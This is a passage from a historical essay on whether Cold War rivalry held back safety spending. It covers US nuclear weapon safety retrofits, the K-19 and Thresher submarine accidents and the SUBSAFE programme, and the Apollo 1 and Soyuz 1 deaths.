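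The Pentagon replied on 20 March 1979. It endorsed the goal in principle but said it preferred to replace older weapons rather than retrofit them, and would allow retrofits only if they did not interfere with the production of new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more study of ten weapon systems and excluded 17 others.

Most of what is known about the dispute comes from one side. Stevens took part in it, and Schlosser relied heavily on interviews with Stevens and Peurifoy. The dates and terms of the Fowler letter and the 1979 reply are reliable, but the opponents might have described their own motives differently.

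### What the retrofits would have cost

Peurifoy estimated that a retrofit would cost about $100,000 per weapon. The White House budget office estimated that retrofitting the Air Force's two most widely used bombs would cost $360 million, enough for 3,600 weapons at Peurifoy's price. In 1979 the Air Force was planning to spend at least $10 billion on fitting B-52s with cruise missiles, so the two retrofits would have cost less than 4% as much.

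The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, which worked on the effects and handling of nuclear weapons, warned that retrofits were costly and "in all probability will reduce funds available for future weapons". This comes close to arguing that safety spending would hold the United States back in the arms race, because the future weapons were meant for use against the Soviet Union. But an agency can object to losing money for new equipment even when no rival is about to overtake its country.

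The Pentagon accepted a retrofit for the Mark 28 hydrogen bomb, which was at the top of Brodie's list. The Mark 28 was the most widely deployed bomb of Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the nuclear bombers. Work on adding strong links, weak links and a unique-signal switch began in 1984 but stopped a year later because the programme had run out of money, when American military spending was near its highest level of the decade. The retrofit resumed in 1988, and the last Mark 28s retired in 1991. Many of the bombs probably never got the new parts, or had them for only a short time.

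Cotter also abolished several posts in 1977 to save money. Stevens records that the number of officers working on nuclear safety in that office fell from three to one, and the remaining post had a lower rank. In air transport, a limit on the amount of plutonium per aircraft meant that some flights carried only a few weapons. In 1975 an Air Force colonel, Marvin Sullivan, recommended raising the limit to 60 kilograms, which would have saved about $18 million a year.

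Sullivan also argued that the change would improve safety, because fewer flights would mean fewer crashes. Scientists from the laboratories replied that each crash would then be worse. Carrying twice as much plutonium on half as many flights leaves the average amount at risk unchanged, but it makes a very bad accident possible. Cotter shelved the proposal. The civilian weapons agency later stopped flying such weapons, partly because of the risk analysis the scientists had been working on, but the military continued to fly them.

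### Grand Forks and the SRAM-A

On 15 September 1980 a B-52 on alert caught fire at Grand Forks air base in North Dakota with twelve nuclear weapons on board. The wind blew the flames away from them. In 1988 Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told a closed Senate hearing that the accident could probably have been "worse than Chernobyl" if the wind had blown the other way. Later in the week of the fire, a Titan II missile exploded in its silo at Damascus, Arkansas, killing one man and throwing its warhead out of the silo.

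Grand Forks was a near miss of the kind the Fowler letter had described, because the older weapons were on an aircraft full of fuel. Nobody knows whether they would have exploded in the fire. Batzel's comparison with Chernobyl suggests widespread contamination, which conventional explosive in a fire can cause without any nuclear reaction.

An Air Force study in 1980 disputed Sandia's claim that old weapons behaved unpredictably in accidents, but it recommended speeding up the Mark 28 retrofit and taking "extraordinary steps" against fire until the retrofit was finished. Schlosser says the Air Force followed neither recommendation. Stevens, however, credits Strategic Air Command with improvements to fire-fighting and to the way crews started engines on alert. Perhaps the Air Force improved its fire precautions, but by less than the study had recommended.

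The last major dispute was over the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried. Its warhead, the W69, had been on Fowler's list. In 1988 Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, led a review of how the Energy Department managed weapon safety. About a thousand SRAM-As were still on alert aircraft. Moe briefed the Pentagon without result. Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia in the spring of 1989, and Peurifoy showed him a picture of the Grand Forks fire during a half-hour briefing. Glenn spoke to the energy secretary, James Watkins, who spoke to the defence secretary, Dick Cheney.

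Even that took more than a year to have any effect. In May 1990 Congress held hearings, and R. Jeffrey Smith of the Washington Post published a series of articles about unsafe warheads. Smith reported that Pentagon officials had held up a safety report to the president for more than three months because it mentioned the SRAM-A. In June Cheney ordered SRAM-As off alert aircraft, and in December he made the order permanent. Watkins, who Moe recalled saying that an accident would be "really embarrassing", seems to have been the first senior official to treat the matter as a problem for the president.

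The Drell panel reported in the same month, sixteen years after the Fowler letter. It found that 52% of American nuclear weapons had the enhanced electrical system at the start of 1990, and 25% had insensitive explosive. The panel was concerned that serious issues had "remained unattended for so many years".

Most of the progress had come from new weapons. By the late 1980s modern designs had replaced most of the types on Fowler's list, so Cook and Narath had been partly right that replacement would solve the problem. Peurifoy had helped by refusing to approve any new bomb or warhead without the devices. In this respect the arms race improved safety, because a country that had stopped building weapons would have had to pay for retrofits or keep its old weapons unmodified.

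### Readiness and the race argument

When the armed services opposed safety devices, they usually cited readiness. According to Moe, they often replied, "Our job is to be ready to use these weapons." Spray had the impression that the Pentagon thought the weapons were safe enough and wanted more ability to fight a war.

The military had said much the same about an earlier device, the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. It protects against unauthorised use rather than accidents. In the early 1960s the White House, the laboratories and a congressional committee wanted these locks on the weapons that NATO allies held in Europe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness." Hostility lasted for years. In 1968 a Livermore scientist could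 not get clearance for an official tour of NATO sites, and Stevens says people openly attributed this to his support for advanced locks.

Strategic Air Command resisted locks in its bombs for almost twenty years. When it accepted them, its bombers needed new cockpit control boxes, which Sandia was to produce. Peurifoy quietly had a unique-signal generator built into the boxes, so the Air Force got the aircraft equipment for strong links without having to agree to pay for it.

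The services had practical reasons to distrust these devices. Designers speak of "always/never", meaning that a weapon must always work when the president orders it and never go off otherwise. A device meant to prevent an unauthorized or accidental explosion could also stop the weapon from working when ordered. The batteries in early locks could run down without warning, making the weapon impossible to unlock. In the mid-1960s a safety mechanism in the W47, a warhead for submarine missiles, worked so badly that there was almost no confidence that the warheads would explode when they were supposed to. Livermore spent four years trying to repair it, and the Navy eventually replaced all the warheads.

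But the concern about readiness is not quite the same as the race argument. Bombers stood on alert because a Soviet attack might come with very little warning, which would have been true even if the United States had been far ahead. A retrofit also takes a bomb out of service only while technicians are working on it. None of these objections to the retrofits was that the Soviet Union was catching up and would gain from the delay. The more common complaints were that the old weapons were safe enough, that new ones were coming, and that Sandia was interfering in the military's business.

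The last of these was partly about pride, and Sandia's managers had a similar pride in 1974. Peurifoy later wrote that the major disagreements had been with Sandia's senior management and with the civilian agencies that ran the weapons programme. These people had a customer to keep happy and a reputation to protect, but no bombers to keep ready. Both pressures would have existed without the Soviet Union.

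According to Moe, the Air Force had two respectable arguments by 1990. It had improved its procedures since the Grand Forks fire, so another such fire was unlikely, and only a few of the old weapons remained, all due to leave service within months. The accident record gave the Air Force some support, since there were 31 serious accidents up to 1968 and only one afterwards, the explosion at Damascus. Ending the airborne alert, which required no new device, probably explains much of the improvement.

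The second argument, that new weapons would replace the old ones, is less convincing because Cook and Narath had already made it in 1974. A retrofit is poor value for a weapon with a short remaining life, but the W69 stayed on alert for nearly sixteen years after the Fowler letter.

Congress asked Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, for a separate assessment. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* (September 1990), Kidder pointed out that no American weapon had ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. He thought a retrofit could probably fix the W69, if necessary, without a nuclear test. Another solution was to keep the missile away from alert aircraft until it was retired. Kidder also wanted the government to stop flying nuclear weapons in peacetime and to keep armed bombers away from busy runways, because he thought aircraft posed the greatest risk of a serious accident.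 These measures would have reduced readiness somewhat and cost very little money. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert.

### The Trident II warhead

In 1983 the Navy chose conventional explosive for the W88, the warhead of its new Trident II missile. Insensitive explosive would have made each warhead safer but heavier, and the Navy would have had to carry seven warheads per missile instead of eight, accept about 10% less range, or settle for a lower yield.

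The Navy had a case for exempting its submarine missile warheads from the requirement to use insensitive explosive. A warhead in a submarine's missile tube is much less likely to meet burning jet fuel or hit the ground at speed than a bomb under a wing. Kidder knew of no accident with a submarine missile that had scattered plutonium, but thought the exemption obliged the Navy to take extra care when it handled and loaded the warheads. The danger was greater than for a warhead on its own, because the propellant in the missile's third stage could itself detonate and could spread an explosion from one warhead to the others.

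The Drell panel criticised the choice in 1990, writing that the country now had "different perceptions of its strategic needs" and that the public felt very differently about safety. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, thought the panel was worried above all about politics, because an accident that spread plutonium might turn the public against nuclear weapons, as had happened with nuclear power.

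The Trident II decision is the closest that warhead safety came to fitting the race argument. The Navy gave up a safety feature to get a powerful, long-range warhead that could threaten well-protected Soviet targets. But the Air Force was preparing for the same war, and its MX missile carried the W87, which entered service in 1986 with the electrical system, insensitive explosive and a "fire-resistant pit", a metal shell that holds the plutonium even if the plutonium melts. In *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, an update of the earlier report, Kidder (1991) gave the W87 an A for safety and the Trident II's newer W88 a C. Both warheads were built during the same rivalry with the Soviet Union, so that rivalry can't fully explain the W88's lower grade. It also mattered that the Navy believed submarines were a gentle environment and that a submarine missile can carry only so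 much weight.

Replacing the W88's explosive meant changing the part of the weapon that produces the nuclear explosion, and in 1990 designers wanted nuclear tests to confirm that a changed design would work. The electrical devices are outside that part, so they needed no nuclear tests. In September 1990 Kidder estimated that replacing the W88 would take one or two additional tests. The 1991 update raised the estimate to three or four if the Navy used the W89, a modern warhead originally meant for another missile, and about five for an entirely new design. Giving an A to all three types of ballistic missile staying in service would take 11 to 13. The estimates rose partly because the government had shut its plutonium factory at Rocky Flats, near Denver, so builders might have to reuse plutonium from retired warheads.

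These numbers mattered because many people wanted a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. Von Hippel says that in 1990, with the Cold War ending, warhead safety became the weapons laboratories' leading argument against a ban. They had argued earlier that the Soviets could cheat, and then that old warheads would become unreliable. The laboratories' safety warnings in 1990 therefore deserve some scepticism. Peurifoy's campaign deserves much less, because it had started sixteen years earlier and was mainly about electrical parts that needed no nuclear tests.

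The panel and Kidder agreed on most of the practical repairs but disagreed on how far to go beyond them. The panel wanted aggressive study of completely new designs, including one that would keep the plutonium in a separate container from the explosive until just before the warhead reached its target. Kidder agreed that this would virtually rule out scattered plutonium, but said that it would require very many tests and make the weapons perform worse. Insensitive explosive would make the W88 safer, but tests so far suggested that the warhead already met the existing requirements, which had never included a numerical standard for plutonium dispersal.

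The United States stopped nuclear testing in September 1992, and the Navy kept the W88. Drell later concluded that a redesign was no longer warranted. The government finished the first refurbished W88 in 2021. The overhaul replaced the warhead's ageing conventional explosive with new conventional explosive. The W76, the Navy's other submarine warhead, also uses conventional explosive.

The Air Force is getting the safer explosive for its land-based missiles. The W87-1, a new version of the MX warhead, is due to replace the W78, which still has conventional explosive. Kidder listed a similar replacement in 1991 and estimated that it would take three or four nuclear tests, but the laboratories now plan to do it without any.

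## Submarine safety: K-19, Thresher and the SUBSAFE programme

In July 1961, a reactor accident on the Soviet submarine K-19 killed at least eight men, but the Soviet government kept it secret. The US Navy began paying for safer submarines after its nuclear submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. It had been doing so for twenty years when it chose a riskier explosive for its Trident II warhead in 1983.

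### K-19

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union was well behind the United States in long-range nuclear weapons, and the Americans were about to send Polaris missiles to sea in nuclear submarines. Cryptologic Almanac's *The Widowmaker*, a declassified 2003 history by the US National Security Agency, says the Soviets had no equivalent submarine until 1970. Until then they relied on stopgaps. K-19 was the first of these with nuclear power, and its missiles had a range of only 300 nautical miles.

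K-19 took 25 months from keel-laying to commissioning in November 1960. Thresher, also begun in 1958, took 38. On one test dive, water entered K-19's reactor compartment because workers had left out a gasket. In February 1961 part of one reactor system lost pressure for unknown reasons, but the navy still sent K-19 on a large exercise that June. Its captain, Nikolai Zateyev, wrote in a memoir quoted by Awesome Stories that he had wanted the navy to perfect one or two experimental boats before building more, but it did not.

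On the morning of 4 July 1961, in the North Atlantic, a pipe burst in the cooling system of one of K-19's reactors. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept giving off heat and could melt without cooling water. The submarine had no backup cooling system. Bivens (1993), who interviewed Zateyev and other survivors, reports in *Submarine Crew's Bravery, Sacrifice Told After 3 Decades* that engineers had been so eager to launch the boat that they did not install one.

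The crew could not reach the broken pipe, so they welded together a new cooling line. Zateyev sent volunteers into the reactor compartment in teams of three, for five to ten minutes at a time, wearing raincoats and gas masks. Boris Korchilov, a 20-year-old lieutenant, came out after five minutes, tore off his mask and vomited. The new line cooled the reactor. A Soviet diesel submarine answered the distress call and took off the crew, and a tug towed K-19 home. Korchilov and seven others died within three weeks. Survivors say radiation killed another 14 of the 139 men on board over the next two years.

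The link between the missing equipment and the deaths is unusually direct, because the men died building by hand the backup system that the shipyard had left out. But the claim that the shipyard left it out because of haste comes from survivors speaking three decades later. Zateyev, who had commanded the boat, also had a reason to blame the builders, although an official investigation cleared him. No Soviet memo or minutes show anyone rejecting a backup system because the Americans were ahead.

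The American history supports the survivors' accounts of the general pressure to catch up and of the February warning, but it is weaker evidence about the accident itself. The United States did not detect the accident at the time, so the Almanac's description probably comes from later Russian accounts. It gives a radiation level of about 5 roentgens an hour, at which a man would receive less than one roentgen in ten minutes. A fatal dose is several hundred roentgens, so the figure cannot describe the reactor compartment.

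The cause of the burst pipe is also in dispute. Zateyev said photographs from the investigation showed that a welder had dripped molten metal on the pipe and damaged it. Nikolai Mormul, a retired Soviet admiral, blamed a test on shore in which workers without a pressure gauge put the pipes under twice the permitted pressure. Either would be poor workmanship. Haste makes that more likely, but it also happens in yards with plenty of time. The 14 later deaths are hard to check because doctors falsified the crew's medical records, recording nerve damage instead of radiation sickness.

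### The loss of Thresher

Thresher was the first of a class designed to hunt Soviet submarines. Its test depth, the greatest depth at which it was supposed to operate, was about 1,300 feet, nearly twice that of earlier American designs. A leak at that depth lets water in faster and leaves the crew less time. A submarine can rise by blowing compressed air into its ballast tanks, which pushes the water out, or by driving upwards under power. Thresher's designers had made the tanks smaller to make the submarine faster and quieter, so in a serious flood the crew depended on the reactor to reach the surface.

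The Navy already knew that its pipes were leaking. In August 1961 the office of the Navy's top officer wrote that such incidents "continue to occur with alarming regularity". Thresher had about 3,000 pipe joints sealed with silver alloy and exposed to sea pressure. During its last overhaul, at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, workers used ultrasound, then a new method, to test 145 of the older joints and found 14% below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the boat's joints would have been substandard.

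The shipyard then stopped testing. Dean Axene, Thresher's first captain, told Callaghan that this was because the people in charge of the overhaul agreed that the boat could not otherwise return to sea in a reasonable time (*Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster Upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities*, 1987). They had some technical grounds for confidence. According to an analysis of the inquiry's testimony published by the U.S. Naval Institute, senior officers believed that a joint was sound if it had survived more than 40 trips to test depth.

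On 10 April 1963 Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 220 miles east of Cape Cod. In 2003 the admiral responsible for the technical rules on submarine safety set out the Navy's view of what had probably happened (Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*):

1. One or more pipe joints failed and water flooded the engine room. The crew could not get to the equipment they needed to stop it.
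2. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment. The reactor shut down and the boat lost propulsion.
3. The crew blew air into the ballast tanks, but ice blocked the air pipes.
4. The boat grew heavier and sank until the sea crushed its hull.

The ice formed because the air in the system was damp, and compressed air cools sharply when it expands through a narrow opening. Strainers meant to keep dirt out of the valves created such openings. The Navy found this out only after the sinking, when the court of inquiry ordered a long test of the ballast system on Thresher's sister ship Tinosa at the pier. Until then, crews had tested these systems for a few seconds at shallow depth. The Navy could have run the longer test before Thresher sailed, without new equipment.

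Some doubt that a big leak came first. Bryant (2019), a Navy captain who requested the inquiry's records, points out that the wreck shows a violent implosion. Water from a large leak would have filled the hull and balanced the pressure outside. The naval writer Norman Polmar came to believe that the boat lost propulsion first. Thresher was running its reactor's cooling pumps at high speed, which took power from the steam-driven generators. If those generators stopped, the pumps would stop too and the reactor would shut down. At low speed, the pumps could have run on the battery.

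This version puts more of the blame on Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme and was famous for being strict about safety. His staff had worked out how to drive a submarine for a few minutes on the heat left in its reactor after a shutdown, but they had not approved the procedure for general use. Rickover testified that this heat would have been enough to get Thresher to the surface. Callaghan, relying on an interview with the former Navy secretary and his assistant, says that Rickover seems to have persuaded the court to drop its recommendations about reactors. Rickover's staff made the changes anyway, without publicity.

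Whichever failure came first, Thresher's ballast system should have been the last safeguard, but it did not work. Rickover had warned several Navy offices in 1961 about the system's small capacity. Those who accepted this weakness saw it as a trade-off for better performance.

Rear Admiral C. A. Curtze, deputy head of the Navy's shipbuilding bureau, admitted to Congress in 1964 that "we moved too fast and too far" in military capabilities while safety fell behind. Bryant sees reasons to believe that competition with the Soviet Union contributed to Thresher's loss. Competition certainly explains why the Navy wanted a deep-diving boat so soon. But the officers who stopped the ultrasound tests wanted a ship back from the yard, as officers in any navy often do, and there is no record of them mentioning a Soviet lead. A Soviet naval officer wrote in 1964 that the Americans had tested Thresher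 with "criminal haste", at a time when the K-19 accident was still secret.

### What SUBSAFE requires

The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, in June 1963, less than two months after the Thresher sank. The programme is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and to ensure it can surface if water comes in. It therefore covers the hull, the pipes and valves exposed to sea pressure, and the systems needed to recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

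To certify a submarine, the Navy checks its design, materials, construction and testing. Each step must produce objective quality evidence, such as a weld record or a pressure-test result, signed by the person who did the work, and even a perfect weld does not count without a record. Auditors inspect a sample of the work and the records before the boat goes on sea trials, and a second review follows before it can operate without restrictions. Anyone who opens up a certified system has to document the work and show that the system is back in its certified condition. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical parts at fixed intervals.

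Three offices have to agree before a submarine gets its SUBSAFE certificate. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, the technical authority sets the engineering rules, and the safety office runs the audits. Any of them can stop certification until the others have dealt with its objection. Only the technical authority can grant exceptions, so a programme manager who is behind schedule cannot waive a rule.

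This is close to independent oversight, but all three offices belong to the Navy. For a submarine coming out of a major overhaul, the safety office is even part of the directorate whose head signs the certificate. Its independence depends on the Navy continuing to respect it. The Navy set up the safety office as a separate organisation in 1985. A mid-1980s review, which became more urgent after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, found complacency and a tendency to treat standards as goals. The 1963 court of inquiry had made almost the same criticism of Portsmouth.

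### Money and delay

SUBSAFE slowed the Navy from the start. The Navy restricted how deep its submarines could dive, and eventually every boat had to go into a shipyard for long inspections and refits. Workers replaced or tested pipe joints, installed fast-closing valves and added an emergency system that sends air straight into the ballast tanks through large pipes. Tinosa's completion was delayed because X-ray records of some hull welds were missing. Thresher had taken 13 months from launch to commissioning. Flasher and Greenling, two boats of the same class that were under construction when Thresher sank, took 37 and 43 months. The safety changes probably explain much of the difference, though both boats were also 13 feet longer than Thresher.

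The dollar cost of SUBSAFE is harder to isolate. Callaghan says that safety changes substantially raised the price of submarines. He compares the first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, which cost about $100 million, with the Seawolf, projected in the 1980s to cost $1 billion per boat. Inflation alone would have raised the first figure to more than $400 million, and the Seawolf was a far more capable boat. The comparison supports the claim that submarines became expensive, but it does not show how much SUBSAFE cost.

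### Losses before and after

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Between then and Sullivan's testimony in 2003 it lost one, Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate. The Navy was doing the SUBSAFE work as boats became due for overhaul, so some were still sailing without it five years after Thresher, which was a deferral in the terms used for the other cases. Sullivan says the evidence indicates that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss, so it is hard to count Scorpion for or against the programme.

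After fifty years of SUBSAFE, the Navy had never lost a certified submarine, according to Orzalli, a former chairman of the programme's oversight committee. The usual comparison with the 16 earlier losses somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because most of them happened before 1946. Only three came between then and 1963, about one every six years. At that rate the Navy would have lost six or seven more submarines by 2003. It lost one, which was not certified. That is still a large improvement, although better training and more reliable equipment must have helped.

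The Soviet Navy lost more submarines and had more serious accidents than the US Navy. A fire aboard K-19 killed more than two dozen men in 1972. In April 1989 a Soviet nuclear submarine sank in the Norwegian Sea, killing 42 people, and another was in trouble off Norway that June, as Time reported.

### Why rivalry did not block the spending

A lost submarine cannot fight, so the emergency ballast system protected an expensive weapon as well as its crew. That made SUBSAFE easier to justify than a safer bomb, which is no better at hitting its target. But military self-interest cannot fully explain the programme, because the Soviet Navy had the same interest. Replacing K-19's reactors took about two years, and Zateyev complained that the early boats were "not combat worthy".

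The greater difference was publicity. The whole country knew about Thresher within days, and Congress held hearings at which admirals had to explain the untested joints. K-19's crew had orders to keep quiet, and according to FAS's *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize*, the secrecy lasted until 1990. It also helped that the court could not establish one cause for Thresher's loss, because the Navy then had to look for faults everywhere.

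It also mattered who was responsible. In 1963 the court found that no organisation had submarine safety as its sole task. The Navy could fix that by itself because it bought and repaired the submarines and supplied the crews. Responsibility for nuclear warheads was shared between the armed services and the civilian weapons agency, so each could wait for the other to act.

The Navy was less willing to fund safety equipment that had little military use. After Thresher, a review group called for twelve small rescue submarines to take crews off sunken boats, but the Navy built only two. Costs had risen enormously, and experts thought a rescue very unlikely because submarines spend most of their time over water too deep for a crew to survive a sinking. John Craven, who directed the project, also said that classified missions took most of its budget and that rescue work was "a convenient cover",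 so in this case rivalry probably did compete with safety for money.

Forty years after Thresher sank, with the Soviet Union gone, Sullivan was worried that compulsory staff reductions were making it hard to keep enough engineers to oversee submarine construction and maintenance properly.

### Did the Americans fall behind?

In 1987 the Soviet submarine force was about three times the size of the American one. Callaghan thought that in a long war the Navy might regret buying fewer, more reliable boats. However, the Navy had planned before 1963 to use better submarines against a larger Soviet force, so SUBSAFE did not create the gap in numbers, though it may have widened it. The Soviets got their equivalent of the Polaris submarines in 1970, soon after the American refits, but they had been working towards one since the 1950s.

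The Navy gave up little in the quality of its boats. It kept Thresher's basic design, which was still the model for modern submarines 25 years later. The Los Angeles class of the 1970s gave up some diving depth, but Rickover made that choice to fit a heavier reactor.

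## The first moon race: Apollo 1, Soyuz 1 and the years after

In the 1960s, NASA was trying to land men on the Moon before the Soviet Union did. It received an enormous budget and a public deadline on the argument that the country was in a race. In 1967, three American astronauts and a Soviet cosmonaut died within three months of each other in spacecraft that were not ready for crews.

### The price of six months

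Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on 12 April 1961. Eight days later President Kennedy asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, whether there was any space programme "in which we could win". The Soviet rocket engineer Boris Chertok, in *Rockets and People*, quotes the answer Johnson got from Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket designer. Von Braun thought the Americans had an excellent chance of landing a crew first, and that an all-out crash programme could do it in 1967 or 1968. In May Kennedy asked Congress for a landing "before this decade is out". The federal budget's historical tables show what followed:

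| Fiscal year | NASA spending ($ billion) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.7 | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1.3 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 2.6 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 4.2 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5.1 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 5.4 | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 4.7 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 1.9% |

Artemis, the current American programme to return to the Moon, has never had anything like the 1966 share.

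Even this growth was too slow for Brainerd Holmes, who ran crewed flight at NASA. In November 1962 he wanted about $427 million more for the current year, and Time magazine reported that the Moon programme, Apollo, was in trouble without it. Holmes was apparently the magazine's source, according to Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo*. On 21 November Kennedy called in Holmes and NASA's administrator, James Webb, and secretly recorded the discussion.

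Holmes's charts showed a first landing in May 1967 with the extra money and October 1967 without it. In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Webb says he doubts the money would save any time. He had been limiting contractors' spending. McDonnell, which was building the two-man Gemini capsule, wanted $25 million a month, and Webb had allowed it $16 million. His deputy Robert Seamans added that a crash programme that ran into trouble could take longer to sort out than "a better paced program".

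Kennedy said the Moon programme was, "whether we like it or not, in a sense a race", and that coming second by six months would be "very serious". He thought most other space research could wait. He told Webb that he was "not that interested in space" and that only beating the Soviets justified spending so much so quickly. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, pointed out that nobody knew what the Moon's surface was like and that landing on it blind could end in "a terrible disaster". Kennedy accepted that any research essential to the landing should have the same priority as the landing itself.

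The president made the race argument plainly, and Webb, the head of NASA, resisted it. But nobody at the meeting proposed spending less money or time on safety, and NASA did not get the extra $427 million. Webb set out his own priorities in a letter nine days later. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design, there was no more discussion after that of extra money for an earlier landing.

The Soviet Union was also further behind than Kennedy supposed. In 1962 it had bigger rockets, but no programme to land a man on the Moon. Air & Space Magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* dates the Soviet commitment to August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. That commitment was largely a response to the American effort. Soviet managers were most alarmed by an American test in May 1964 that put a dummy Apollo spacecraft into orbit. Two months later Sergei Korolev, their chief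 designer, persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to try to reach the Moon first.

Kennedy had doubts by September 1963. In another recording, which the JFK Library (2011) released, he worries that without a military use the landing would "look like a stunt". He died two months later, but the deadline stayed in place.

### The Apollo 1 fire

Webb's other deputy, Hugh Dryden, had told Kennedy that when NASA set its internal dates, "you schedule it as tight as you can" to keep up the pressure. By late 1965 North American Aviation, the company building the Apollo spacecraft, was well behind. General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, took a team to inspect the company and wrote to its president that December that he was "definitely not satisfied" with its progress. His review covered late deliveries, overspending and poor workmanship. In it he pressed the company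 to work faster as well as better, but he did not warn about fire.

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed into the first Apollo spacecraft meant to carry a crew, for a rehearsal of the countdown. The launch was less than four weeks away. The rocket had no fuel in it. Several features of the cabin, each with a reason behind it, combined to kill them:

1. Technicians filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure outside, to imitate conditions in space, where the pressure is higher inside than out. That is more than five times as much oxygen as ordinary air contains. In orbit the pressure would have been about 5 pounds. NASA used pure oxygen because it needed lighter and simpler equipment than a mixture of gases, and the earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules had used it on the pad without a fire.
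2. The cabin was full of things that burn fiercely in oxygen, including nylon netting and Velcro. The crew had raised this in August 1966 with Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft for NASA. Shea told his staff to have the cabin cleaned up, but much of the material was still there in January.
3. The inner hatch opened inwards, so that in space the cabin's own pressure would hold it shut. Opening it took at least a minute and a half. The fire raised the pressure within seconds, and after that nobody could have pulled the hatch in.

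The men died from breathing toxic gases. It took about five minutes to get the hatches open from outside.

The Apollo 204 Review Board (1967) sent Webb its report on 5 April, with all findings unanimous. It thought that a small fault in equipment or wire insulation had probably started the fire. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, records that the site's own safety office considered the key finding to be that the organisations in charge had "failed to identify" the test as hazardous. As a result, the special precautions for hazardous tests did not apply. A Senate report excerpted in NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) adds that nobody had closely restricted the amount or location of flammable material.

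In its findings, the board did not name the schedule as a cause, but it described a spacecraft whose builders were behind. North American delivered it with 113 significant engineering changes outstanding and issued another 623 afterwards. On the evening before the test, NASA issued 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure. The board said the revisions had not contributed to the fire but had left the staff too little time to learn the procedure. In its view, the Apollo team had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety".

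A shortage of money explains very little about the Apollo 1 fire. NASA had more money than any space agency before it, and the cheapest precaution, filling the cabin with air instead of oxygen for the ground test, would have cost almost nothing. A shortage of time explains more, since people who are closing hundreds of open items before a launch date rarely reopen a question they think earlier flights have settled. But NASA had chosen the oxygen and the hatch several years earlier, mainly for reasons of weight and reliability. There is no record of anyone at NASA defending either choice by saying that the Soviets were close, and no cosmonaut had flown for 22 months when the fire broke out.

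### Soyuz 1

That gap was the main reason the next Soviet flight went ahead. The Americans had flown ten Gemini missions since the last cosmonaut landed in March 1965, and the Soviets planned to respond with a new spacecraft, Soyuz. They would launch one Soyuz with one man on board and a second with three the next day, dock them, and have two of the three climb across to the first.

The three uncrewed Soyuz tests before Soyuz 1 all went badly, according to *Fifty years later*, an article in The Space Review by the historian Asif Siddiqi. In November 1966 the first spacecraft could not point itself correctly for its return and was lost. In December the second never left the ground, and an explosion wrecked the launch pad. The third came down in February 1967 with a hole burned through its heat shield and sank in a lake.

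Mission planners then debated whether to fly a fourth uncrewed test. Most of the designers and engineers recommended going straight to a crewed flight. One objector, Ivan Prudnikov, thought the strengthened heat shield needed more testing. On 25 March the commission in charge of the defence industry asked whether the equipment would work, and General Nikolai Kamanin, who trained the cosmonauts, said there was "full confidence". Earlier that month Kamanin had told Warsaw Radio that the Apollo fire was the result of unnecessary haste and that the Soviets were in no such hurry.

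Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 on 23 April. One solar panel failed to unfold and a sensor needed for steering fogged up, so controllers cancelled the second launch and ordered Komarov to return. During the descent, a small parachute failed to pull out the main one, which was stuck in its container. The reserve parachute then tangled with the small one, which was still attached. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour, killing Komarov.

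The official inquiry blamed the parachute's container. It was open to the thin air outside while the cabin around it was at sea-level pressure, and the difference squeezed its walls inwards onto the parachute. The Space Review explains that none of the three earlier capsules could have revealed this, because one was destroyed before it could land, one never flew, and the hole in the third had let the pressure equalise. According to a second explanation that circulated among engineers, factory staff had baked the capsule's heat protection without the parachute containers in place, and the resin left the inside of the compartments rough and sticky. Workers at the factory denied this. Vasily Mishin, the chief designer, long believed that someone had packed the parachute badly.

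Under either of the first two explanations, the second Soyuz had the same fault. If Komarov's ship had worked properly in orbit, the other three cosmonauts would probably have died too. If a fourth uncrewed flight had survived reentry, its parachute would very likely have jammed as well, without killing anyone. The skipped test is therefore a good example of missing safety work that led directly to a death, though the parachute system had passed at least four drop tests and none of the people who objected to the flight had suspected the parachute.

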